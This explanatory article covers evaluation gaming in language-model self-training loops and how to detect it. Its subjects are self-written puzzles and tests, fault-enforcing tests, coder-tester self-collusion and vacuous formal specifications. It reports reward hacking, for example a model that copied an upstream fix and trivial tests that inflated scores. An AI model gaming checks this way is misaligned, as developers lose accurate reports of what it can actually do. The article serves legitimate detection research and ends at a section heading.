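# Evaluation gaming in self-training loops on automatically verified data, and how to detect it

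## How a model trains on its own automatically checked work

A self-training loop is a cycle in which a language model produces data, an automatic check selects some of it, and a training step updates the model on the selection. The model may solve existing problems, or it may write the problems too. The check is a program, so nobody has to read the output before the model trains on it. The program might run tests on code, compare a final answer with a stored one, or check a formal proof line by line.

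Training on automatically checked work needs problems with reliable answers, which people write slowly and at some cost. A model that writes its own problems and has its answers checked by machine can continue for as long as there is computing power. Developers now do this at scale. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its model was beginning to construct its own training tasks, though this ability was still "far from perfect". The lab trains the model to construct better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents (models that use tools over many steps) that write programming tasks and the tests for them. The Xiaomi team adds that running tests does not by itself guarantee reliable supervision, because tests can miss required behaviour or reject acceptable work.

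The automatic check often selects the work the model trains on and also supplies the score developers use to track progress. A check that accepts bad work can therefore spoil the training data and raise the score at the same time.

### The steps of the loop

One round of a full loop runs as follows.

1. A *proposer* writes a new task.
2. A *solver* attempts the task, usually several times.
3. A *verifier* accepts or rejects each attempt.
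4. A *data filter* decides which tasks and solutions enter the training pool.
5. A training step updates the model on the pool, and the next round uses the updated model.

The proposer and the solver are often the same model under two prompts. In the notation of *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer produces a task x, the solver samples k attempts y₁ to yₖ, and the verifier v scores each attempt 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. The *solve rate* of the task is the average score, s(x) = (v(x, y₁) + … + v(x, yₖ)) / k. If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts, the solve rate is 0.25. Some loops also train the proposer, and a common reward for it is 1 − s(x), given only when the solve rate is strictly between 0 and 1. The proposer therefore gets the most reward for tasks that the solver can solve, but rarely does.

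The verifier checks each attempt, and the data filter selects what the model will train on. In simple loops, the same rule does both. But the filter may also discard a task whose solutions all passed, for instance because the task is a duplicate. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) therefore models the filter, which it calls a gate, as a separate component.

The simplest loop has no proposer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with questions that had known answers and GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). After seeing a few worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question. The loop kept the reasoning that ended in the known answer, trained the original model on it, and used the trained model to attempt the questions again. When the model missed a question, it received the right answer as a hint and wrote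 reasoning that led to it. The loop removed the hint before training on that reasoning. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. GPT-J trained to answer directly, without reasoning, reached 60.0%. On GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%.

The filter in STaR checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA offers five choices, so a guess passes about one time in five regardless of the reasoning, and Zelikman and colleagues found accepted examples that merely restated the question and asserted the answer. When they sampled more varied attempts to collect more training data, the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and its written working on arithmetic gradually became meaningless.

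### Two ways to update the model

*Fine-tuning on accepted samples* is ordinary language-model training on a small, selected set of texts. It raises the probability that the model assigns to each next word of the accepted outputs, and it does not use the rejected outputs.

*Reinforcement learning* uses rejected outputs too. The model makes several attempts, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and the update makes attempts with higher rewards more likely and the others less likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024). *Tulu 3* gave a response 10 points if the check found it correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Many versions compare attempts at the same task, so a task that every attempt passes or every attempt fails gives the model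 nothing to learn from, and *MiMo-V2.6* drops such groups of attempts.

The two methods are closely related. Zelikman and colleagues showed that keeping only correct samples approximates a reinforcement-learning update, since a reward of zero cancels the contribution of every wrong answer. Both methods update the model based mainly on whether its answers pass the check, and a rising reward is weak evidence of broader improvement. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, the reward on training problems rose in all three domains, and so did the test scores in those domains, but the average over a wider set of evaluations did not always rise. It fell sharply once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point.

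### Programming puzzles

The early form of the full loop, in which a model writes both the tasks and the solutions, used programming puzzles, which are unusually well suited to automatic checking. *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) defines a puzzle as a short Python function f and a solution as an input that makes f return True. Running f checks a proposed solution, so there is no need for an answer key, and there is no English description to misread. The puzzles range from joining two strings to finding a factor of a very large number. The accompanying collection, P3, contained 397 problems, including some open questions in mathematics.

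Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, built a loop on this format. They showed a model a random series of human-written puzzles, without solutions, and had it continue the list with new ones. A filter removed duplicates, code that did not parse, and puzzles that could be solved by trying a set of simple inputs. These inputs were whole numbers from −10 to 100, strings such as "cat" and "foo", and some short lists. The filter removed about half the new puzzles. The same model then made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, writing small programs whose output served as the input to f. A Python interpreter ran each program with a one-second limit. The researchers kept at most eight correct solutions per puzzle, favouring the shortest, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting puzzle-solution pairs.

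The experiments used three sizes of the open model GPT-Neo, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each model produced 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs in a first round and a million in a second. Codex, a much larger code model from OpenAI, also generated a million pairs, though outsiders could not fine-tune it. The test was 228 human-written puzzles that played no part in training. For the largest GPT-Neo model the results were these:

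| Training data | Test puzzles solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 checked solutions to human-written puzzles | 10.5% |
| 1 million checked pairs from the 125M model | 15.4% |
| 1 million checked pairs from the 1.3B model | 18.9% |
| 1 million checked pairs from the 2.7B model itself | 20.6% |
| 1 million unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| 1 million checked pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

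Training on data it had written itself nearly tripled the model's score. The two Codex rows come closest to isolating the interpreter's contribution, because they use the same generator and number of pairs, and checking accounts for the difference between 21.5% and 38.2%. Most of the gain came in the first round. Haluptzok and colleagues stopped after the second, which used forty times as much data for a modest improvement.

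Some of the generated puzzles are good exercises. Here is one from Codex, slightly simplified:

```python
def f(x):
    parts = ["Hello", "there", "you!"]
    return x == x[::-1] and all(x.count(p) == 4600 for p in parts)
```

The input must be a palindrome, a string that reads the same in both directions, and contain each of the three fragments exactly 4,600 times. Codex solved the problem by repeating each fragment 4,600 times and then appending the whole string in reverse, which takes some understanding of how reversal affects the count.

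The next puzzle comes from the 125M model, again with the inessential parts removed:

```python
def f(s):
    for c in s:
        assert c in s
    return True
```

The function checks that each character of s occurs in s, so every string passes. The original also includes a list of characters that the code never uses, and the same list appears in a human-written training puzzle that asks for a string containing all of them. The small model seems to have garbled that puzzle by looping over the answer instead of the list. According to the published description of the filter, "cat" should have been enough to exclude the generated puzzle, yet it is among the samples printed from the 125M dataset.

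The interpreter returns the same result for a solution to either puzzle. The loop slightly favors the empty one, because a pair enters the pool only if the solver succeeded, and weak solvers succeed on easy puzzles. Haluptzok and colleagues similarly found that the checked puzzles were shorter than the unchecked ones, because longer puzzles more often went unsolved. When they read a sample by hand, they found puzzles with unused inputs, a puzzle in which the perimeter of a triangle was confused with its side, and others that did not test what they appeared to test.

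The main result still holds. The scores in the table come from human-written puzzles, so generating many empty exercises could not have raised them directly. Even the 125M model's data doubled the larger model's score. If the evaluation had used freshly generated puzzles, the table would be very hard to interpret.

### Measured success and true success

*Measured success* is the share of attempts that the loop's own verifier accepts. *True success* is the share of attempts that do what the task should require. A *false positive* is a wrong or empty solution that the verifier accepts. *Evaluation gaming* means raising measured success without raising true success, whether or not the model intends it. For example, a model too weak to write a working puzzle can write an unfailable one by accident. Evaluation gaming becomes *reward hacking* when the check serves as the reward and training reinforces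 the behaviour. An *illusory gain* is a rise in measured success that an independent measurement does not confirm.

A verifier can produce false positives even when it runs its check perfectly, because the check itself can be the wrong one. This is true even of a Python interpreter, which makes no mistakes about whether f returned True. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) contains an experiment that isolates this problem. The model receives six digits and a table that turns each digit into a pair of digits, and has to write out all six pairs. The verifier compares only the last pair with the correct answer, and it never errs in that comparison. However, a response with five wrong pairs and a correct last one earns the same reward as a fully correct response. A blind guess at the last pair succeeds one time in four, compared with one in 4,096 for the whole string.

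Tests for real software have the same gap, though it is less obvious. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 recorded solutions from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which had earned their reward, and ran each alongside the known correct fix. For 19.4% of the solutions, the two behaved differently in a situation that the bug report described. Rajan then used a language model to review those differences, and it classed 6.9% of all the solutions as wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. That figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewing model.

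Sometimes a model submits correct code without doing the work the task was meant to require. Xiaomi's engineers found their model installing a newer release of the package it was supposed to repair and copying the published fix. The code rightly passed the tests, but the task was meant to require working out the repair from the bug report, and *MiMo-V2.6* classifies the behaviour as reward hacking. Verifiers also reject some valid work. These false negatives waste data and can distort what the model learns, but they lower measured success, so they are less likely to explain inflated scores.

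### When the mix of tasks changes

Measured success can also rise with a flawless verifier and a model that has learned nothing. Suppose a loop contains two sorts of task. The solver succeeds on every easy task and on 25% of the hard ones. If e is the share of easy tasks, then

measured success = e × 100% + (1 − e) × 25%.

When 20% of the tasks are easy, measured success is 40%, with 20% from the easy tasks and 20% from the rest. If the proposer drifts until 60% of its tasks are easy, measured success becomes 70%, with 60% from the easy tasks and 10% from the rest. Measured success has risen by 30 percentage points, although the solver performs the same as before on both kinds of task.

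The reverse can also happen. Suppose the solver improves from 25% to 40% on hard tasks while the share of easy tasks falls back from 60% to 20%. Measured success drops from 70% to 52%, and someone watching only that number would conclude that training had made the solver worse.

Something like this second case happens in practice. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a model both to write questions (the proposer) and to answer them with a search engine (the solver). When they trained both roles, success inside the loop rose and then dipped because the questions were getting harder, while accuracy on outside benchmarks kept improving. When they froze the proposer and trained only the solver, success inside the loop climbed to nearly 90%, but accuracy on two outside question sets rose for a while and then fell. Lu and colleagues attribute that fall to the solver overfitting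 to one fixed kind of question. Although its success rate inside the loop looked worse, the run that trained both roles produced the better model, which averaged 49.5% over seven benchmarks, compared with 44.2% for the frozen-proposer run and 41.5% for the starting model.

A success rate measured inside the loop is therefore hard to interpret unless the tasks stay fixed or the developers report results separately for each level of difficulty. The usual remedy is a *held-out audit*, which evaluates the model using tasks and a grader that were not used in training or selection. The 228 human-written puzzles come close to this, although they have the same format and style of check as the training puzzles.

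### Where illusory gains come from

Illusory gains have three main sources. One is checks that accept wrong work, as in the digit-pair experiment and the coding data. The damage they do depends on the *precision of the accepted data*, the share of accepted items that are correct. This precision varies with both the solver's ability and the verifier's error rate.

Another problem is that tasks can lose their content. The verifier may be working correctly, since a string that solves an empty puzzle does solve it, but passing such a task shows nothing and training on it teaches little. The danger is greater where the loop also trains the proposer, as in Absolute Zero (2025), because the proposer's reward may then favour tasks that don't help the solver learn.

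The remaining source is noise, which looks like progress when only the gains are counted. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer per problem each time. On the second test, the model solved 6 problems it had failed on the first and failed 9 it had solved. Someone who had run a training method between the tests and counted only the newly solved problems could have reported six discoveries.

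Selection can also do this through the choice of test questions. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, ran a loop similar to the puzzle loop. A model with four billion parameters wrote short programs in the language Lua, an interpreter supplied their true output, and the model trained on programs whose output it had predicted wrongly at least once. The first exam consisted of 889 programs that the untrained model had failed in all four attempts. When the untrained model then took the exam, it got 12 right. After one round of training, four parallel runs scored between 92 and 131. This overstates the improvement, because a model tested only on its past failures has almost no room to score lower and will almost inevitably score higher. On a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, chosen without regard to the model's answers, the same round raised the average score from 8.3% to 8.7%. Two further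 rounds, on a growing pool of programs, raised it to 16.7%.

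## Tests that the model writes for its own code

A programming puzzle includes its own check, but most programming tasks are described in English, and someone has to write tests for them. A *unit test* runs a program on one input and compares the result with an expected output. Good tests are scarce. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human-written tests for most programming-contest problems are proprietary, and that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a public collection of coding problems, are wrong. A self-training loop can get around the shortage by having the model write both the tests and the program.

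When a model writes both a program and its test, it may make the same mistake in both, which lets the incorrect program pass.

### A faulty median function

Suppose the task is to return the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes this:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

With an odd number of values, the median is the middle one after sorting, and the function is right. With an even number, the median is the average of the two middle values, and the function returns the upper of the two instead. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it gives 3, where the answer is 2.5. Now the model writes its tests:

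```python
assert median([3]) == 3
assert median([5, 1, 3]) == 3
assert median([9, 2, 7, 4, 1]) == 4
```

All three pass. They also reach 100% *line coverage*, which is the share of the program's lines that run during testing. Any one of them would reach it alone. Coverage cannot expose this fault, because the fault is a missing case, and a missing case has no line to count. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) for this reason adds a second measure to line coverage, the share of buggy programs that the tests reject. (Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and counts how many make a test fail, works on the same principle.)

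A more telling way to judge a test is to run it on the faulty program and on a corrected one. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests into four classes by the two outcomes. For the median function the classes look like this:

| Test | Faulty program | Corrected program | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
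| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `median([5, 1, 3]) == 3` | passes | passes | weak |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2` | fails | fails | invalid |

A self-training loop has no corrected program to run the tests on, so it produces only the column for its current program. In that column, weak tests and tests that enforce a fault both look like successes.

### Empty tests and easy inputs

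The weakest tests assert almost nothing, for example that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` is not `None`. This test passes even though its input triggers the fault. A suite can also check very little even when each test looks reasonable. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that if every test for a yes/no function expects `True`, a function that always returns `True` passes them all, so they select tests with varied expected outputs.

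Easy inputs are a subtler problem, because the tests can pass a bad program even when every expected output is right. He and colleagues give the example of a program that adds up the distance from every node of a tree to the root. A naive program walks each path separately, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the naive program finishes in time on random tests. It times out only on a large tree shaped like a chain, which the test writer has to think to include.

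Models have been poor at writing tests that expose faults. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) compared fifteen models, and the best exposed 43.8% of the faults. It exposed 52.2% in programs that gave wrong answers and 21.2% in programs that ran too slowly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are surely better, but a loop that begins with a small open model starts at about this level.

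Adding more and harder test inputs does help. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how DeepMind altered existing test inputs to make up to 200 new ones per problem. Together with filtering, this cut the estimated rate of false positives in its dataset from 62% to 4%. Going further, He and colleagues prompt a model to describe several flawed programs for a problem, identify situations in which they would fail, and write code that generates such inputs. Compared with existing tests, theirs raised the precision of the accepted programs by about 11 percentage points on average and by up to 40 on harder problems. A model can produce difficult inputs fairly easily, but a test also needs the correct outputs, and here those come from human-written solutions. The pipeline runs up to eight of these solutions on every input and uses their outputs if two solutions agree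 on more than 90% of the inputs.

### Tests that preserve a fault

When no trusted solution exists, the quickest way to get an expected output is to take it from the program being tested. A model that reads or runs the faulty median function can record 3 as the expected median of [1, 2, 3, 4], instead of 2.5. The test then passes while the function is faulty and fails once somebody fixes it.

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often this happens in three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They took 145 past code changes and planted 60,780 small faults in them, such as an altered constant or a reversed comparison. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to catch when shown the correct and faulty versions side by side. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small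 Anthropic model, only the faulty version and up to six turns to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed.

| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so a call with default settings crashed. The generated test asserted that the call should raise an error.

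The percentages understate the problem for anyone using such a tool. Test generators normally discard tests that fail on the current code, which would include every test that reveals the fault. The researchers kept the failing tests only to count them. Of the passing tests, which a generator would keep, about 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault. Between 83% and 91% of those still passed only on the faulty code at the end of the history that the researchers followed. The projects' own tests later caught the fault in 36.3% of cases in SciPy, but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

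The faults are artificial, and the selection favoured ones that existing tests miss, so the rates do not transfer directly to mistakes that a model makes by itself. The SciPy figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8.4% to 26.2%. But a self-training loop can easily adopt the same rule of keeping a test if the code passes it. A test that enforces a fault would then both admit the wrong program to the training data and reject the right one.

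### A misreading shared by code and tests

Hiding the program from the test writer prevents the tests from copying the program's output, but the model can still misinterpret the task in the same way when writing both. For example, a model may treat the upper middle value as the median of an even-length list. This error is plausible, since Python's standard library has a separate function, `median_high`, that returns exactly that value. Such a model will write a faulty `median` function and, without seeing that function, will also write the test `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3`.

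Lin and colleagues give an example from their own loop. The task was to return the greatest common divisor of two numbers as text in the form "GCD(a, b) = result". The first round's tests checked for the bare number, so a program that overlooked the formatting instruction would have passed and one that followed it would have failed. By the third round, the tests checked for the formatted text.

### Sol-Ver: keeping what agrees

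The loop, called Sol-Ver, has the simplest rule of the designs described here. If a program passes the tests, the loop keeps both. Lin and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

1. The model reads snippets of open-source code and writes programming problems inspired by them, about 103,000 in all.
2. For each problem it writes several candidate programs.
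3. It writes test inputs, then works out the expected output for each one several times, with written reasoning. The most common answer becomes the expected output.
4. The loop selects tests that together reach many branches of the program and have varied outputs.
5. It runs the programs. If at least one passes every test, the loop treats that program and the tests as correct.
6. The model is fine-tuned on the agreeing pairs, and then trained on preferences: programs that passed against programs that failed, and the majority's expected output against the minority's.

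In the first round only 45% of the problems produced any agreement. After three rounds the results on two outside benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises) and LiveCodeBench (recent contest problems), were these:

| Measure | MBPP before | MBPP after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 38.6% | 41.0% | 18.2% | 27.2% |
| Expected outputs correct | 42.7% | 51.8% | 20.1% | 41.5% |
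| Wrong programs accepted by its tests | 12.8% | 9.6% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

Human-written tests confirm the gains. Agreement between programs and tests inside the loop also rose from round to round, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of better tests. The second row of the table supports that inference. The rise in agreement would not be enough on its own, since agreement also rises when programs and tests come to share more errors. The last row is less encouraging, because although the model got much better at predicting outputs on LiveCodeBench, its tests still let through nearly as many wrong programs as before.

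Before any training, the agreement signal was weak. Lin and colleagues sampled several programs for each MBPP problem and picked the one that did best on the model's own tests. The model solved 35.0% of the problems this way, against 38.6% when it wrote only one program. The comparison is not quite clean, because the single program came from the model's most probable choices and the others from random sampling, but selection by tests should still have helped. When the rule was relaxed so that programs that passed only some of the tests could also serve as good examples, the training set doubled in size and the MBPP score after the first round fell from 40.8% to 36.0%.

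Sol-Ver seeds its problems with outside code snippets and uses problem templates from the training sets of MBPP and two other benchmarks. It uses no human-written tests or solutions to decide what to keep, so nothing in the loop can correct a misreading that the model makes consistently.

### CURE: rewarding tests that separate programs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different use of tests. A model writes many programs and many tests, runs all of the programs on all of the tests, and submits the program that passes the most. For this to work, a correct program has to score higher than a wrong one. The probability that it does is the *reward precision*:

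P( R(a) > R(b) | program a is correct and program b is wrong ),

where R counts the generated tests that a program passes.

The researchers derive when this probability is high. Let pᵤ be the share of generated tests that are correct, p₀₁ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and p₀₀ the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Then each test does one of three things. With probability pᵤ(1 − p₀₁) it gives the correct program a point and the wrong one nothing. With probability (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀ it does the reverse. Otherwise the two tie. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore

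μ = pᵤ(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − pᵤ)p₀₀.

If μ is above zero, reward precision approaches 1 as the number of tests m grows, and is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). If μ is below zero, precision approaches 0, so adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely. The bound is loose when m is small. With μ = 0.5 and 16 tests, it guarantees a precision of only 39%.

A faulty program can outscore a correct one even when most of the tests are correct. Suppose that out of ten tests for the median function, seven use odd-length lists and have the right answer, one uses an even-length list and has the right answer, and two use even-length lists but wrongly give the upper middle value as the answer. The correct program passes the eight correct tests. The faulty program passes nine, the seven with odd-length lists and the two wrong ones. The correct program's average lead per test is therefore negative, μ = 0.8 × (1 −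 7/8) − 0.2 × 1 = −0.1.

The CURE training method turns μ into a reward for each test. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for a task, and the loop runs the programs on those tests and on the trusted tests that come with the task. Programs that pass all the trusted tests count as correct. A generated test earns a point for each wrong program it rejects if it accepts every correct program, and loses a point for each wrong program it accepts if it rejects any correct one. For example, if six median functions are correct and four return the upper middle value, the test that expects 2.5 earns +4, the one that expects 3 earns −4, and any odd-length test earns 0.

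Wang and colleagues tried a simpler reward that gives one point to any test that all correct programs pass, which would favour the odd-length tests. With this reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with the full reward.

Training raised the accuracy of generated tests by 37.8 percentage points, averaged over two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 and five benchmarks. The accuracy of programs written in a single attempt rose by 5.3 points, and the accuracy of programs chosen from 16 candidates using 16 tests rose by 9.0 points. CURE needs no reference solutions, but it needs trusted tests for each of its roughly 4,500 training problems because both rewards depend on them. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained another model with tests from a trained CURE model as the only reward, and it improved about as much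 as with trusted tests. However, the CURE model that wrote those tests had itself been trained with trusted tests.

### Code-A1: a separate model that attacks the code

In CURE, the test writer sees only the task. A tester that could also read the program could target its weak spots. But Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different group, argue in *Code-A1* that giving the tester this access is dangerous when one model plays both roles. The model is rewarded when its code passes, so it can write weak tests for code it can see, and the reward it gains as a programmer makes up for what it loses as a tester. They call this *self-collusion*.

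One remedy is to train two models with opposed rewards. The coding model writes eight solutions to a problem. The testing model reads the problem and one of the solutions, then writes five tests meant to break it. The loop runs each test on a reference solution, discards tests that crash or repeat, and corrects any wrong predicted outputs. The coding model's reward is its pass rate. Half of the testing model's reward is the share of its tests that were valid as written, and the other half rises as the coding model fails more of them. The loop also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier solutions failed and runs new solutions on these too, so that old bugs do not return.

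In one published example, the coding model had to find all distinct triples of numbers in a list that add up to a target. Its solution sometimes returned the same triple twice, but it passed both the eight tests supplied with the problem and the tests that the testing model wrote before training. After training, the testing model wrote a test with the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposes the bug.

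The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks, for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21% | 60.84% | 68.35% |
| Fixed tests from the dataset | 56.23% | 65.14% | 70.37% |
| One model in both roles, tests written without seeing the code | 55.88% | 64.67% | 70.39% |
| Code-A1 | 56.95% | 66.15% | 70.72% |

Most of the gain comes from training on any reasonable tests. Code-A1 adds between 0.3 and 1.0 points over training on the fixed tests. The paper describes the fixed tests as human-annotated, but they come from KodCode, which is presented as a synthetic dataset, so this is not firm evidence that generated tests are better than human ones.

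The paper also never measures self-collusion directly. Its single-model comparison hides the code from the tester to prevent collusion, and the researchers did not run a version that allowed it. The experiments do show a related failure. When the researchers rewarded the testing model only for the validity of its tests, it drifted to trivial ones, and the coding model's reward rose while its training suffered. This happened even though the tester and coder were separate models, because the tester's reward did not depend on how hard the tests were.

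Code-A1 needs a reference solution for each of its 9,688 training problems. Its two models start from the same checkpoint, so they are likely to misread a task in the same way, and their opposed rewards would not reveal the mistake. The reference solution would reveal it, because it overrides the tester's expected output.

### When agreement is evidence

Without trusted tests or reference solutions, the only evidence of correctness in a loop is agreement between the model's code and its tests. The reliability of that evidence depends mainly on how often a wrong program passes a wrong test.

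Suppose a model writes a correct program 40% of the time and, independently, a correct test suite 40% of the time. Correct programs pass every correct suite and fail every wrong one, while wrong programs pass 20% of correct suites and 5% of wrong ones. Then 22.6% of programs pass their suites, and 71% of those programs are correct. Now suppose the program and the tests often share the same misreading of the task, so that wrong programs pass 50% of wrong suites instead of 5%. The pass rate rises to 38.8%, which would look like an improvement to a developer tracking it, but only 41% of the accepted programs are correct, barely more than the 40% from accepting every program.

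So errors can be common as long as they are scattered. There are usually many ways to get an output wrong, and two unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same wrong number. This is why even bad tests can be useful. In *CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), only 14.6% of the tests that Qwen2.5-7B wrote before any special training were correct. Choosing among 16 programs with those tests still gave 22.1% accuracy, compared with 19.0% for an average program. Most of the wrong tests rejected good and bad programs alike, so they did not affect which program was chosen.

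If the answer is yes or no, a program and a test that are both wrong about an input must agree, because there is only one wrong answer. The CURE paper names such tasks, along with ambiguous problem statements, as cases where its assumption can fail. The assumption also does not hold for tasks with several acceptable answers, because a correct program can fail a correct test by giving a different valid answer. In He and colleagues' collection, 25.4% of the problems need a special comparison function for reasons of this kind.

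CoSPlay uses agreement between a model's programs and tests to improve both, without training or trusted data. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, then uses each set to correct the other over up to five rounds. CoSPlay replaces programs that fail every test. It also rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, excluding tests that none pass, because that test may match a particular wrong program, a problem Hu and colleagues call "spurious Code-UT coupling". It then selects the test that the most programs pass, excluding tests that all pass, and has the model repair the programs that fail it. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of correct tests from 14.6% to 78.3%, and accuracy from 22.1% to 33.2%, slightly above a CURE-trained model of the same size.

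The majority was therefore right often enough on average, but nothing in the procedure corrects it when it is wrong. If 14 of the 16 median functions return the upper middle value for an even-length list, only two agree with the correct test, so the procedure rewrites that test. The wrong test, which agrees with the other 14, becomes the standard the model uses to "repair" the two correct programs.

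Using the same terms as CURE, Hu and colleagues calculate that passing more tests is a sign of correctness only if the share of correct tests exceeds p₀₀ / (1 − p₀₁ + p₀₀). With the error rates that CURE reports after training, this threshold is about 13%, which is easy to meet. In the example with ten median tests it is 89%, so the 80% that were correct were not enough. If a model is too weak for a set of problems, its share of correct tests can fall below the threshold, and Hu and colleagues expect no stable improvement in that case. A very strong model has few bad programs or tests left to replace, so the updates mostly add noise.

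These formulas also assume that the tests are independent of each other, but tests from one model are not. A hundred tests that all use odd-length lists provide little more evidence than one. Using tests from newer versions of the same model does not add much independence either. For its third round, Sol-Ver accepted only programs that passed the tests from both the first-round and second-round models. On MBPP, the combined tests were 51.12% accurate, compared with 51.01% for the second-round tests alone.

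## Formal specifications that prove too little

A hundred tests of a median function can all miss lists of even length. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving a claim about every permitted input. The loop still depends on the claim being the right one, and in many loops a model also writes the claim.

### Specification, implementation and proof

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) divides a formally verified program into three parts. The *specification* states in logical notation what the program may receive and what it must return. The *implementation* is the ordinary code. The *proof* is a set of extra statements that help the verifier confirm that the code meets the specification. A typical one is a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds each time the program goes round a loop. The verifier reads all three and returns 1 if the proof succeeds for all permitted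 inputs, and 0 otherwise.

Specifications contain *preconditions*, marked `requires`, which limit the inputs, and *postconditions*, marked `ensures`, which describe the output. The programming language Dafny is built around such specifications, and Verus adds them to Rust. In Lean, which mathematicians use to check proofs, the statement of a theorem serves as the specification.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as *sound* if it never accepts a program that is unacceptable for the task. A test suite is not sound, because a wrong program such as the faulty median function can pass it. Verus is sound, barring bugs in Verus itself and the software beneath it. It is not *complete*, which would mean accepting every acceptable program, because it rejects some correct code whose proof it cannot find.

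Whether Verus is sound depends on what "acceptable" means. Wilf and colleagues treat the task x as the specification and count a program as acceptable if it satisfies x. Verus is sound in that sense. If an acceptable program is one that does what somebody wanted, soundness fails wherever the specification differs from what they wanted. The verifier cannot detect the difference because it has only the specification.

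### A sorting specification that an empty list satisfies

Here is a sorting function in Dafny:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires only that whenever position i comes before position j in the result, the value at i is no larger than the value at j. The function returns an empty list, which has no two positions to compare, so it verifies for every input. A single test that sorts [2, 1] would have caught the mistake.

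Adding conditions helps, but it is easy to stop too early:

| What the specification requires of the result | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| In order | Returns an empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | Returns the right number of zeros |
| In order, same length, every value taken from the input | Repeats the input's first value |
| In order, same length, same set of values | Turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 1, 3] |
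| In order, each value as often as in the input | None |

Only the last specification describes sorting. In Dafny its extra condition is `multiset(r) == multiset(a)`, where a multiset records how often each value occurs.

Preconditions can also make a specification trivial to satisfy. With `requires |a| == 0`, the function only has to handle empty lists. The precondition `requires false` permits no input, so every program verifies.

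Dafny can accept nearly all of a model's programs even when almost none of them have postconditions. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 follow a published method that writes programs in Dafny before converting them to Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, and 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The model was following the method's own example prompt, which has none either. The example puts the expected results in statements that Dafny checks only when the program runs, so acceptance showed little more than that the code was well formed and would terminate.

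Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a function or condition defined in the separate specification file. This count is strict, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge, because it excludes meaningful postconditions written out in full inline. A program with such a reference can still be wrong. Every verified program in their own pipeline has one, and 11.5% of those programs failed hidden tests on a Rust version of MBPP.

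### Statements that switch the check off

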